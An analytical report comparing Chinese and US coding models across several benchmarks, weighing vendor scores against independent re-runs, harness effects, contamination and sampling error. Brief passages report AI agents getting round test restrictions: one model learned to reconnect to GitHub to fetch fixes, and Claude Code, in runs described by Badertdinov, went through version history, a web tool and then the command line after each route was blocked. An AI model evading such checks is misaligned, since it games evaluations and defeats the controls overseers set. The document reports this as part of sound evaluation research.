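Z.ai made the most informative concession, because it came from the company's own test. A developer that writes the tasks can favour its own model in many ways, so a loss on such a test is more believable than a win. The test, CC-Bench-V2, is an internal set of programming tasks meant to resemble daily work more closely than public benchmarks do. It compares GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and Z.ai's previous model on front-end work (the part of a website or app that the user sees), back-end work (the code behind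 it) and long tasks with many steps.

For the front-end part, each task has a list of requirements. The software first checks that the finished project starts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an agent, then opens it in a browser, clicks through it and gives a pass or fail for each requirement. Because this model is from the same family as GLM-5's rival, it might be expected to favor Claude's work. Z.ai compared its grades with those of human experts on 130 requirements and found that they agreed on 94%. Most disagreements were about visual taste.

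| CC-Bench-V2 (score in %) | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HTML: single requirements met | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| HTML: whole tasks completed | 38.9 | 52.2 |
| React: single requirements met | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| React: whole tasks completed | 34.6 | 39.7 |
| Vue: single requirements met | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Vue: whole tasks completed | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| Back-end tasks | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| Finding the right file in a large project | 65.6 | 64.5 |
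| Chained tasks | 52.3 | 61.6 |

React and Vue are widely used toolkits for building web pages. With Vue, GLM-5 meets more individual requirements than Claude but completes far fewer whole tasks. This is possible because a task counts as complete only if it meets every requirement, so the distribution of failures matters. For example, ten tasks with ten requirements each might have 25 failures in total. If the failures all fall in four tasks, the other six are complete, but if they are spread over seven, only three are. GLM-5's failures are more spread out than Claude's, so its users will more often receive something that nearly works. *GLM-5* openly states that the model meets most individual requirements but falls short of Claude in finishing entire tasks.

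On the other measures, GLM-5 was close to Claude or ahead. Its projects started more reliably. Of those built with the toolkit Next.js, 95% ran at the first check, compared with 80% of Claude's. The two models differed by 1.1 points on the back-end part, which amounts to one of its 85 tasks. GLM-5 was also slightly better at finding the relevant file in a large, unfamiliar project from a description in everyday language.

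GLM-5 falls behind Claude again on chained tasks, completing 52.3% of them to Claude's 61.6%. Z.ai took real changes to software projects that had been made in 3 to 15 successive steps and turned each group of steps into a task. The model does the tasks in order, building on its own earlier work, and after each one the software runs the tests for that task and all previous ones. An edit that looks fine in the second task can break the fourth. Z.ai calls the gap "significant" and attributes it to errors that build up along the chain. SWE-bench Verified, the test behind most of the season's parity claims, can't detect this weakness because each of its problems is a separate repair that starts from clean code.

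## Outside re-runs of the public coding test SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the vendors' coding scores to check, because its tasks are public. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, both of which the model has to pass. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the project still works.

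The original SWE-bench of 2023 has 2,294 tasks. For the Verified version, released in August 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Most of the 500 come from two projects. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counts 231 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. Most of the tasks are also small, with 455 taking under an hour.

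### One small harness for every model

The team that maintains SWE-bench runs a "bash only" leaderboard to compare models without the vendors' own software. Its harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line running Bash, the command language of most Linux terminals, with no special search tool or file editor. Every model gets the same prompt, and the team says it doesn't tune the setup to raise scores.

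On 19 February 2026, two days after the Lunar New Year, Willison reported a fresh run that included most of the new models. Vals AI, an independent testing company, has also run them in mini-SWE-agent and lists the results in its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

| Model (score in %) | Vendor score | Bash-only run | Change | Vals AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 | −4.1 | 76.4 | −4.5 |
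| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 | −4.4 | 74.2 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.8 | −7.2 | 75.8 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 72.8 | −5.0 | 71.4 | −6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 70.8 | −6.0 | 70.0 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 74.2 | −2.0 | 76.4 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 75.6 | – | 78.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | – | – | – | 71.2 | – |

Seed2.0 Pro is missing from Vals AI's list and from the top ten of the February run, so ByteDance's 76.5% has no counterpart here.

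The February scores match across sources, except those for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, lists the same scores for the three older US models and gives the number of tasks solved as 384 for Claude Opus 4.5, 371 for Gemini 3 Pro and 364 for GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.5 has 70.8% in a table that gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* took from the leaderboard, but 71.4% in Willison's description of the chart. That description also gives DeepSeek V3.2 70.8%, while the survey gives it 70.0%, so the description's labels are probably off by one bar.

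Secondary reports also disagree on how many tasks the run used. Willison first wrote 2,294, then corrected it to 500, the number SWE-bench gives for the bash-only board. All ten scores in gu-log's table end in an even digit, which also supports 500. With 500 tasks, each one is worth 0.2 points, so every score must end in an even digit, whereas with 2,294 tasks about half should end in an odd one.

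### How far the claims survive

In the February re-run, the three Chinese models scored an average of 5.1 points below their developers' figures, and the three US models 4.4 points below. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. The small difference between the two averages gives little sign that the Chinese developers inflated their scores more than their US rivals did.

The Chinese models fared worse in Vals AI's runs, losing 6.4 points on average against 2.8 for the US models. Much of the difference between the two testers' results comes from GPT-5.2, which scored three points higher at Vals AI, a difference of 15 tasks in nominally the same harness. Settings may be part of the reason, since SWE-bench ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, one step below its maximum, while Vals AI uses each provider's default configuration with the longest output allowed. The survey includes an example of how much effort can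 affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% on the bash-only board at medium effort, 2.4 points less than in the table above.

Averaging the two runs smooths out some of this. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores 76.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 75.3%, MiniMax M2.5 75.0%, GPT-5.2 74.3%, GLM-5 72.1% and Kimi K2.5 70.4%. MiniMax's claim holds up best. M2.5 is still between Claude and GPT-5.2, as it was in the vendor scores, though the gaps are too small for a 500-task test to distinguish it from either. Its February score of 75.8% is also close to the 76.1% that MiniMax measured in OpenCode, the least favourable of its three harnesses, so the advertised 80.2% looks like the top of the model's real range.

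In the outside runs, GLM-5 trails GPT-5.2 by 2.2 points, the same as in the vendor scores, but its deficit to Claude grows from 3.1 points to 4.5. Kimi K2.5 is 6.2 points behind Claude, compared with 4.1 in Moonshot's table. The outside results contradict the vendor scores most on Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5 led Gemini by 1.6 points and K2.5 led it by 0.6 on vendor scores, but both trail it in both outside runs, by an average of 3.2 and 4.9 points respectively.

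Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty suggests that K2.5 trails Claude Opus 4.5 mainly on tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour. K2.5 solved 66% of these and Claude solved 75%, a gap that accounts for about 23 of the 32 tasks by which Claude leads overall. On tasks that take less than 15 minutes, K2.5 solved 85% and Claude 88%. A test with so many short tasks will tend to make models look closer than they would be on longer work. M2.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the February run, but on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests models on hard questions about large codebases, it scored 10.3 to Claude's 30 in the same harness.

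### The case against a plain harness

Professional developers fix bugs with products such as Claude Code or Codex, and hardly any use a bare harness like mini-SWE-agent. A company may therefore reasonably say that mini-SWE-agent scores understate what its customers get. The Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, found evidence for this when it checked its own set-up on SWE-bench Pro, a harder related test. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the plain Terminus-2 harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 38.3% to 50.7%.

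Part of the reason is that each harness requires commands in its own format, and a model that gets the format wrong fails however well it codes. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) measures how reliably models follow the formats of five coding tools. GPT-5.2 followed the format correctly 84% of the time in one tool and 14% in another. GLM-4.7, Zhipu's model before GLM-5, ranged from 0% to 100%.

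Alibaba also ran SWE-bench Verified on competitors' models in several harnesses. Kimi K2.5 scored 70.8% in mini-SWE-agent, the same as in the February run, and 73.2% in SWE-agent, an older and fuller harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and 78.2%. K2.5 therefore trailed by seven points in the plain harness and by five in the fuller one, close to the four Moonshot reported. The choice of harness also affected the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which got 76.0% in SWE-agent and 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

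When Alibaba ran the other two SWE-bench tests Moonshot had reported, both K2.5 and Claude scored lower. On SWE-bench Pro, using SWE-agent, both scored a little under four points below Moonshot's figures, so the gap between them stayed about the same. On SWE-bench Multilingual, K2.5 scored 63.7%, more than nine points below Moonshot's 73.0%, while Claude scored 71.7%, between two and six points below the scores in the Chinese developers' tables. Alibaba sells a rival model, so it had no reason to inflate either model's scores.

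A tuned harness doesn't always raise the score, either. In Vals AI's runs, the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. GPT-5.5 may have done less work in Codex, where its runs averaged less than two minutes a task, compared with seven in mini-SWE-agent.

Outside re-runs can also score higher than the vendor's own test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports 74.4%, with an error margin of 1.7 points, for Qwen3.5 27B, a small model in the same family as Alibaba's February flagship. Alibaba had published 72.4%. The re-run score is also higher than the 71.2% Vals AI measured for the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus, but that gap reflects differences between the two harnesses more than between the two models.

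### Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the vendors' own harness

The argument about harnesses mostly doesn't apply to Terminal-Bench 2.0, because Z.ai, Moonshot and Vals AI all used the Terminus-2 harness. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives each model one attempt at each of the 89 tasks.

| Model (Terminus-2) | Developers' tables (%) | Vals AI (%) | Tasks solved at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 59.3 | 58.4 | 52 |
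| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2 | 55.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 46 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 41.6 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | – | 41.6 | 37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 40.4 | 36 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 48 tasks with thinking on, which shows how noisy a test of this size is. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of a single run is 5.3 points. GLM-5 solved only two fewer tasks than GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the claim that it is comparable but doesn't reproduce its lead in Z.ai's table. Kimi K2.5 solved ten fewer than GPT-5.2 and sixteen fewer than Claude's better run, and the second gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

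The US models' scores differed from those in the developers' tables by about two points at most, while GLM-5 scored almost seven points lower and K2.5 more than ten. One likely cause of the drops is a difference in time limits. Z.ai gave GLM-5 two hours per task, whereas Vals AI follows the benchmark's time limits, which put slow models at a disadvantage. Neither Z.ai's run nor MiniMax's, which used bigger machines, would have qualified for the official leaderboard, because entrants may not override the limits on time, processors or memory, according to the survey.

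However, Moonshot's 50.8% can be reproduced, though less dependably than Anthropic's score for Claude. Alibaba got 49.4% from K2.5 with Terminus-2 when the model wrote its commands in JSON, a common data format, but 38.8% when it used XML. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.3% with JSON and 58.4% with XML. Vals AI also uses JSON, so the format doesn't explain its low result. The cause could be the time limit, the service that hosted the model or bad luck.

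ByteDance listed GPT-5.2 at 62.4%, far above the 54.0% in the other Chinese tables, very probably because it was quoting a result from OpenAI's harness, Codex. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% with Terminus-2 and 62.9% with Codex. Such differences are normal on this test, where scores varied by 13.6 points or more for half of the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses.

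In May 2026 the benchmark's makers published a corrected version that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some tasks had depended on outside files that had since changed, some gave too little memory or time, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. Z.ai's corrections contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes, so its complaint about ambiguous tasks was sound. Its conclusion that GLM-5 beats Claude once the instructions are clear looks weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most on the corrected version, 12.1 points, while GLM-5 gained 4.9 points in the same harness from Z.ai's own corrections. Opus 4.6 is a newer model and the two sets of fixes are not identical, but Claude evidently had plenty to gain from clearer tasks.

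### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

On 23 February 2026, four days after Willison's post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

First, many tests reject correct work. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw is a test that requires a detail missing from the task description. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features the description doesn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

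Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%, just above the vendor scores of 80% to 81%. The research group Epoch AI had estimated a lower share of faulty tasks, 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed".

The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter that isn't in the issue, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later Django release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task to check for memorized tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a third fix from the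 task's ID alone.

OpenAI had a motive to drop a test on which Claude was ahead, but it had also helped create the test, and it found evidence of contamination in its own model. It didn't estimate how many points memorization adds, and it didn't probe any Chinese model. Its evidence therefore doesn't show whether contamination raises GLM-5's score more or less than Claude's, which is why tests with newer tasks, such as SWE-rebench, are useful.

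A model could look up the answer during this test too, because the project's later history contains the fix. Alibaba saw its own model learn in training to fetch the fix by reconnecting the project to GitHub, even after the obvious links had been removed, so Alibaba blocked such commands. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the later history.

By 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% at Vals AI, which has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer separates them. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, it passed the other 67. It may have remembered those fixes or guessed what the tests checked for, some tests may have been repaired since, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4%, three tasks behind. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) shows the same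 two models 30 points apart on the corrected Terminal-Bench.

OpenAI had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found less memorisation, but it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

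## Coding tests built from fresh tasks

The cloud-computing company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard with new tasks every month. The tasks come from GitHub issues that developers resolved in the previous month, so a model that came out earlier can't have learned the fixes in training. The January and February 2026 sets cover most of the Chinese models. In January those models were well behind the US leaders, but in February GLM-5 had almost caught up.

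### How SWE-rebench makes and runs its tasks

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *SWE-rebench*. Their software searches a public record of GitHub activity for pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved an issue. It keeps those that belong to a Python project, were accepted by the developers, touch 1 to 15 files, and add or change tests. For the first version of the dataset, filters like these cut about 450,000 pull requests to 153,400.

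A language model then reads each project's set-up files and writes installation instructions. The software installs the project and runs the new tests on the old code, then again with the developers' fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails on the old code and all of them pass with the fix. Installation worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects, and 21,336 tasks remained.

Because the process is so automated, it lets through some bad tasks. To screen them out, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on engineers' ratings of SWE-bench tasks, but it was right only 67% of the time about whether a task's tests were fair. For the monthly leaderboard, people also check the final tasks by hand, as Badertdinov (2026) explained in a conference talk also titled *SWE-rebench*. The team starts with about 10% more tasks than it needs, because some faults appear only when an agent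 attempts the task.

SWE-rebench tests every model in the same simple harness, with the same prompt, the settings its developer recommends and a context of at most 128,000 tokens. It runs each model five times on the whole set and publishes the average share of tasks solved, the standard error of that average, and pass@5. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun donated API credits for the runs. These include both US and Chinese companies, so the donations give Nebius no obvious reason to favour either country's models.

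The site flags a result as potentially contaminated if it includes tasks older than the model. The January results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are clean, since all three models came out in 2025. The January results for GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are flagged, because those models came out in February, after the tasks had appeared on GitHub. The rule is strict, because developers usually stop collecting training data well before a release. If some answers did leak into GLM-5 and M2.5, their true January scores would be even lower than the low ones reported.

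Fresh tasks prevent a model from remembering the answers, but they don't prevent a developer from training it on the same kind of task. Nebius published its large dataset for that purpose, and Badertdinov says frontier labs have used it. The leaderboard's own tasks also become public, so newer models can no longer get a clean score on the January and February sets. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, counts 860 public tasks by June 2026.

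### January: a clear lead for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6

The January set had 48 tasks. Where the table has a dash, only the solve rate is available.

| Model, January 2026 | Solved (%) | Run-to-run error (points) | Pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 51.7 | 1.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 1.7 | 60.4 |
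| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.7 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.8 | 0.9 | 58.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3 | 2.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 1.2 | 50.0 |

Z.ai's report *GLM-5* includes most of these results but gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 52.9%. According to AI-RADAR (2026), that score is for Claude Code running Opus 4.6. In the harness that the other models used, Opus 4.6 scored 51.7%, the same as GPT-5.2.

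Another reason to leave finished products out of the comparison is that they may look up the answers, as Claude Code did in runs Badertdinov describes. It first found the later fix in the project's version history. After the team removed that history, it fetched the GitHub discussion with its web tool. When the team restricted that tool, it downloaded the same pages from the command line.

Each model made 240 attempts, five at each of 48 tasks. GLM-5 succeeded on 101 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 105, which supports Z.ai's claim that the two are comparable. The results don't support Z.ai's claim about GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 124 at the xhigh setting Z.ai used for its comparison. GLM-5 also scored 4.6 points below Gemini 3 Pro, although Z.ai says GLM-5 beats it. The near-tie with Opus 4.5 may make GLM-5 look slightly stronger than it is, because Opus 4.5 did unusually badly in January. It had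 ranked first on the October 2025 tasks but finished behind Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 on the January ones.

Two of the new Chinese models showed little or no improvement over older models from the same company. Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 14 fewer attempts than the older Kimi K2 Thinking. GLM-5 succeeded in only two more attempts than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and solved fewer tasks at least once (24 against 27). Z.ai nevertheless concludes from this table that GLM-5 "can effectively generalize to new SWE problems". On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Z.ai reports that GLM-5 scored four points higher than GLM-4.7.

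Every model scores far lower on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax M2.5 lost 41 points, Kimi K2.5 39 and GLM-5 36, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 37, Gemini 3 Pro 30 and GPT-5.2 28. The Chinese models lost more on average, but GLM-5 lost slightly less than Opus 4.5. Some coverage still read the January results as evidence that the Chinese vendors' scores were inflated. Aigazine, for example, contrasted M2.5's 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified with its much lower score on SWE-rebench.

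Some of the automatically collected tasks are unclear or unsolvable, and SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks, so part of the shared drop comes from task quality rather than memorization. The same is true of the 2025 paper, in which DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell from 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified to 21.3% on fresh tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may inflate some of the older scores, but lower task quality would also reduce scores on the fresh tasks.

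### How much of a score is luck

The January set had only 48 tasks, so scores on it are imprecise. For GLM-5's 42%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58 / 48) = 0.071, or about 7 points. For a score near 63% on February's 57 tasks, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 57) = 0.064, or about 6 points.

SWE-rebench reports much smaller errors, 1.2 points for GLM-5 in January and 0.9 in February. These cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the variation from which bugs developers happened to fix that month. Counting both sources, using five runs instead of one lowers GLM-5's January error only from 7.1 points to about 6.7.

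Comparisons between models are more precise than this because the models attempted the same tasks, and only tasks where two models' results differ affect the gap between them. If GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 had opposite results on 8 of the 48 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √8 / 48, or 5.9 points. With separate sets of 48 tasks, it would be about 10 points.

Even so, GLM-5 trailed GPT-5.2 by 9.6 points in January, which would be only about 1.6 standard errors. A real gap is likely, but one month of results isn't enough to confirm it. The 0.8-point difference between GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 is too small to show which model is better.

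### February: GLM-5 nearly level

The February set has 57 tasks from 46 projects, and every model that SWE-rebench (2026) ran in both months scored higher than in January.

| Model, February 2026 | Solved (%) | Run-to-run error (points) | Pass@5 (%) | Change since January (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3 | 0.7 | 70.2 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 64.4 | 1.9 | 73.7 | +13.4 |
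| GLM-5 | 62.8 | 0.9 | 70.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 62.8 | 1.8 | 70.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3 | 0.8 | 75.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | 0.7 | 69.6 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.9 | 1.6 | 71.9 | – |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 59.6 | 0.5 | 71.9 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.7 | 0.7 | 70.2 | +17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5 | 0.7 | 70.2 | +20.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 57.4 | 2.8 | 71.9 | +13.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.6 | 2.1 | 63.2 | +15.0 |
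| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.4 | 0.6 | 63.2 | +14.4 |

GLM-5's gap to GPT-5.2 at medium effort shrank from 8.9 points to 1.6, and its gap to Claude Opus 4.6 from 9.6 to 2.5. It also scored level with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than the models Z.ai had named. Kimi K2.5's gap to Opus 4.6 fell from 13.8 points to 6.8. MiniMax M2.5 hardly gained on GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6 and was still about ten points behind both.

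Most of the parity claims compare the Chinese models with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only GPT-5.2 has a February score. It ran at medium effort rather than xhigh, which probably matters little because the two settings scored only 0.7 points apart in January.

GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once. Opus solved 34 of them in all five runs, and GLM-5 solved 30. GLM-5 therefore seems able to fix as many bugs as Opus but is less reliable, so a developer would see more first attempts fail.

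M2.5 ranks 23rd of 34 entries on the fresh tasks, whereas Willison found it in third place in the February re-run of SWE-bench Verified. The 34 entries include different versions of the same model and some finished products. Contamination could cause such a fall, and so could training aimed closely at SWE-bench's kind of task. A US model fell in the same way. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had reproduced a fix from memory in OpenAI's contamination checks, came second in the SWE-bench run and 26th on the fresh tasks, with 52.5%.

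### Why the gap narrowed

SWE-rebench changed its method between the two months. It removed the limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked demonstration from the prompt, and began supplying the names and signatures of functions that the tests call when a task needed them. It also used new tasks. Any of these changes could have raised scores, but a change could have narrowed the gap only if it helped GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 more than the US models.

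If February's tasks were simply easier and raised every model's odds of success (solved attempts divided by failed ones) by the same factor, that factor would be 1.74, because GPT-5.2's odds rose from 1.04 to 1.81. Multiplying GLM-5's January odds of 0.73 by 1.74 predicts a February score of 56%, and the same calculation predicts about 52% for Kimi K2.5. Both models scored about seven points higher than predicted. MiniMax M2.5 scored 54.6%, close to its predicted 53%. Easier tasks can therefore explain most of the general rise, but not why two of the Chinese models caught up.

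Some evidence suggests that the old step limit hurt Z.ai's models. In an earlier month, the SWE-rebench team noticed that GLM-4.6 reached the limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5 had. GLM-4.7 also gained more than the US models in February. But Qwen3-Coder-Next should have gained the most, since it averaged about 154 turns per task once the limit was gone, and it improved by only 14.4 points. Kimi K2.5 made one of the largest gains while using only slightly more text per task than Claude Opus 4.6. And when the team doubled the limit for GPT-5 in September 2025, its score rose by just two points. Removing the limit may explain part of GLM-5's gain, but it is a poor explanation for Kimi's.

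SWE-rebench's old prompt included a long example in which an agent repairs a small program that lists prime numbers. SWE-rebench removed it because newer models can plan their work and call tools without one. The example took up context and may have pushed models away from how they had learned to work in training. That could have hurt some models more than others, but SWE-rebench reports no run that changes only the example.

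**Function signatures.** Supplying function names makes it possible to solve tasks like the Pylint one in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests require a name that isn't in the issue. This raises all scores but should widen the gaps between them. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible and two models are ten points apart on the rest, the published gap is eight points. It grows to ten once those tasks become solvable. Signatures could narrow the gap only if the US models had been better at guessing the missing names.

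The gap narrowed by 7.3 points between the two months, but luck in the choice of tasks could account for all of it. If GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 again had opposite results on eight tasks, the standard error of their February difference would be √8 / 57, or 5.0 points, and the standard error of the change in the gap would be √(5.9² + 5.0²), or 7.7 points.

The February tasks were also bad at separating strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks every time and failed 17 every time, so its results varied on only six. Badertdinov points out that tasks every model solves add little to a comparison, which makes the test effectively smaller than its task count. Newer versions from three companies did not beat older ones on this set: GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 (62.7%) was level with GLM-5, and MiniMax M2.7 (51.9%) scored below M2.5.

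The two months together are a better guide than either alone. Over the 105 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59.0%, GPT-5.2 at medium effort 58.3%, GLM-5 53.3%, Kimi K2.5 49.1% and MiniMax M2.5 47.7%. If two models had opposite results on 16 of the 105 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 3.8 points. By that measure, GLM-5's five-point deficit to GPT-5.2 could be luck, but the deficits of Kimi K2.5 and M2.5, at nine and nearly eleven points, are probably too large to be luck.

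### SWE-bench Pro and other harder tests

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses harder tasks rather than newer ones. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. When it appeared in 2025, models that scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23% on it, according to Scale Labs. The standard error of a score near 50% is 1.8 points, roughly a quarter of SWE-rebench's. Apart from the broken tasks that OpenAI found, its weakness is that the tasks don't change, so models can learn them over time.

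AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists a vendor-reported score of 55.4% for MiniMax M2.5, almost level with GPT-5.2. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 52%, below the 55.4% the model has in the Chinese developers' tables. On the site's figures, M2.5 is ahead of Claude, and Kimi K2.5 is only 1.3 points behind Claude, but the scores come from different harnesses.

Kimi K2.5 trails Claude Opus 4.5 by more when both models use the same harness. The gap was 4.3 points in Alibaba's SWE-agent runs. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists what appear to be the same runs, along with results from the simpler mini-SWE-agent, where Opus 4.5 led by 7.4 points (50.2% to 42.8%). Even the 4.3-point gap is probably not due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points if the two models had different results on 150 of the 731 tasks. Kimi also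 trailed Opus 4.5 by 5.9 points on SWE-rebench's January set and by 6.2 points in the outside runs of SWE-bench Verified. The results of these three tests, which use different tasks, indicate that K2.5 is a little weaker than Opus 4.5 at repairing code.

CAIS independently measured 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Terminus-2 harness, which is good support for the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. CAIS had found agents copying fixes from a project's version history or from GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked the site. The score was still close to Anthropic's, so copying probably didn't raise Anthropic's figure much. MiniMax's 55.4% has no independent confirmation, and M2.5's results on SWE-rebench make a lead over Opus 4.5 hard to believe.

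Scale AI also keeps a private part of SWE-bench Pro, built from companies' commercial code that no lab could have downloaded from GitHub. Scale AI reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. The gap between the two US models grew from less than half a point to almost three points. A Chinese model that ties with a US one on the public tasks may likewise do better or worse than it on a company's own code, and a buyer can't predict which from the public scores.

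The February models' scores are much further apart on *SWE Atlas*, the codebase test on which MiniMax M2.5 scored 10.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30. In the same harness, Scale Labs reports 36.3 for GPT-5.4 at xhigh, 20.5 for GLM-5, 13.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1 for Kimi K2.5. The three Chinese models rank in the same order as on SWE-rebench in February, but GLM-5 trails Claude by nearly ten points, compared with 2.5 on SWE-rebench. GLM-5 also leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by seven points, so not every US model outscored the Chinese models.

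Larger coding tasks seem to separate models that score similarly on small bug fixes. DeepSWE, a test from mid-2026, uses problems that people wrote for it, so models could not have memorized existing fixes. Its solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had come second on SWE-bench Verified in February.

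By July 2026 Moonshot and MiniMax had replaced their February models with Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. Snorkel AI (2026) tested both new models on Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that also scores solutions on whether they are tasteful, and described the result as "last-gen performance at low cost".

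## Outside tests of reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge

The Chinese developers' scores in mathematics and science were often within a few points of the US flagships'. They stayed close on new problems of a familiar kind, but the gap was much wider on puzzles with hidden answers. GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while Kimi K2.5 solved 12% and GLM-5 solved 5%.

### New problems on familiar tests

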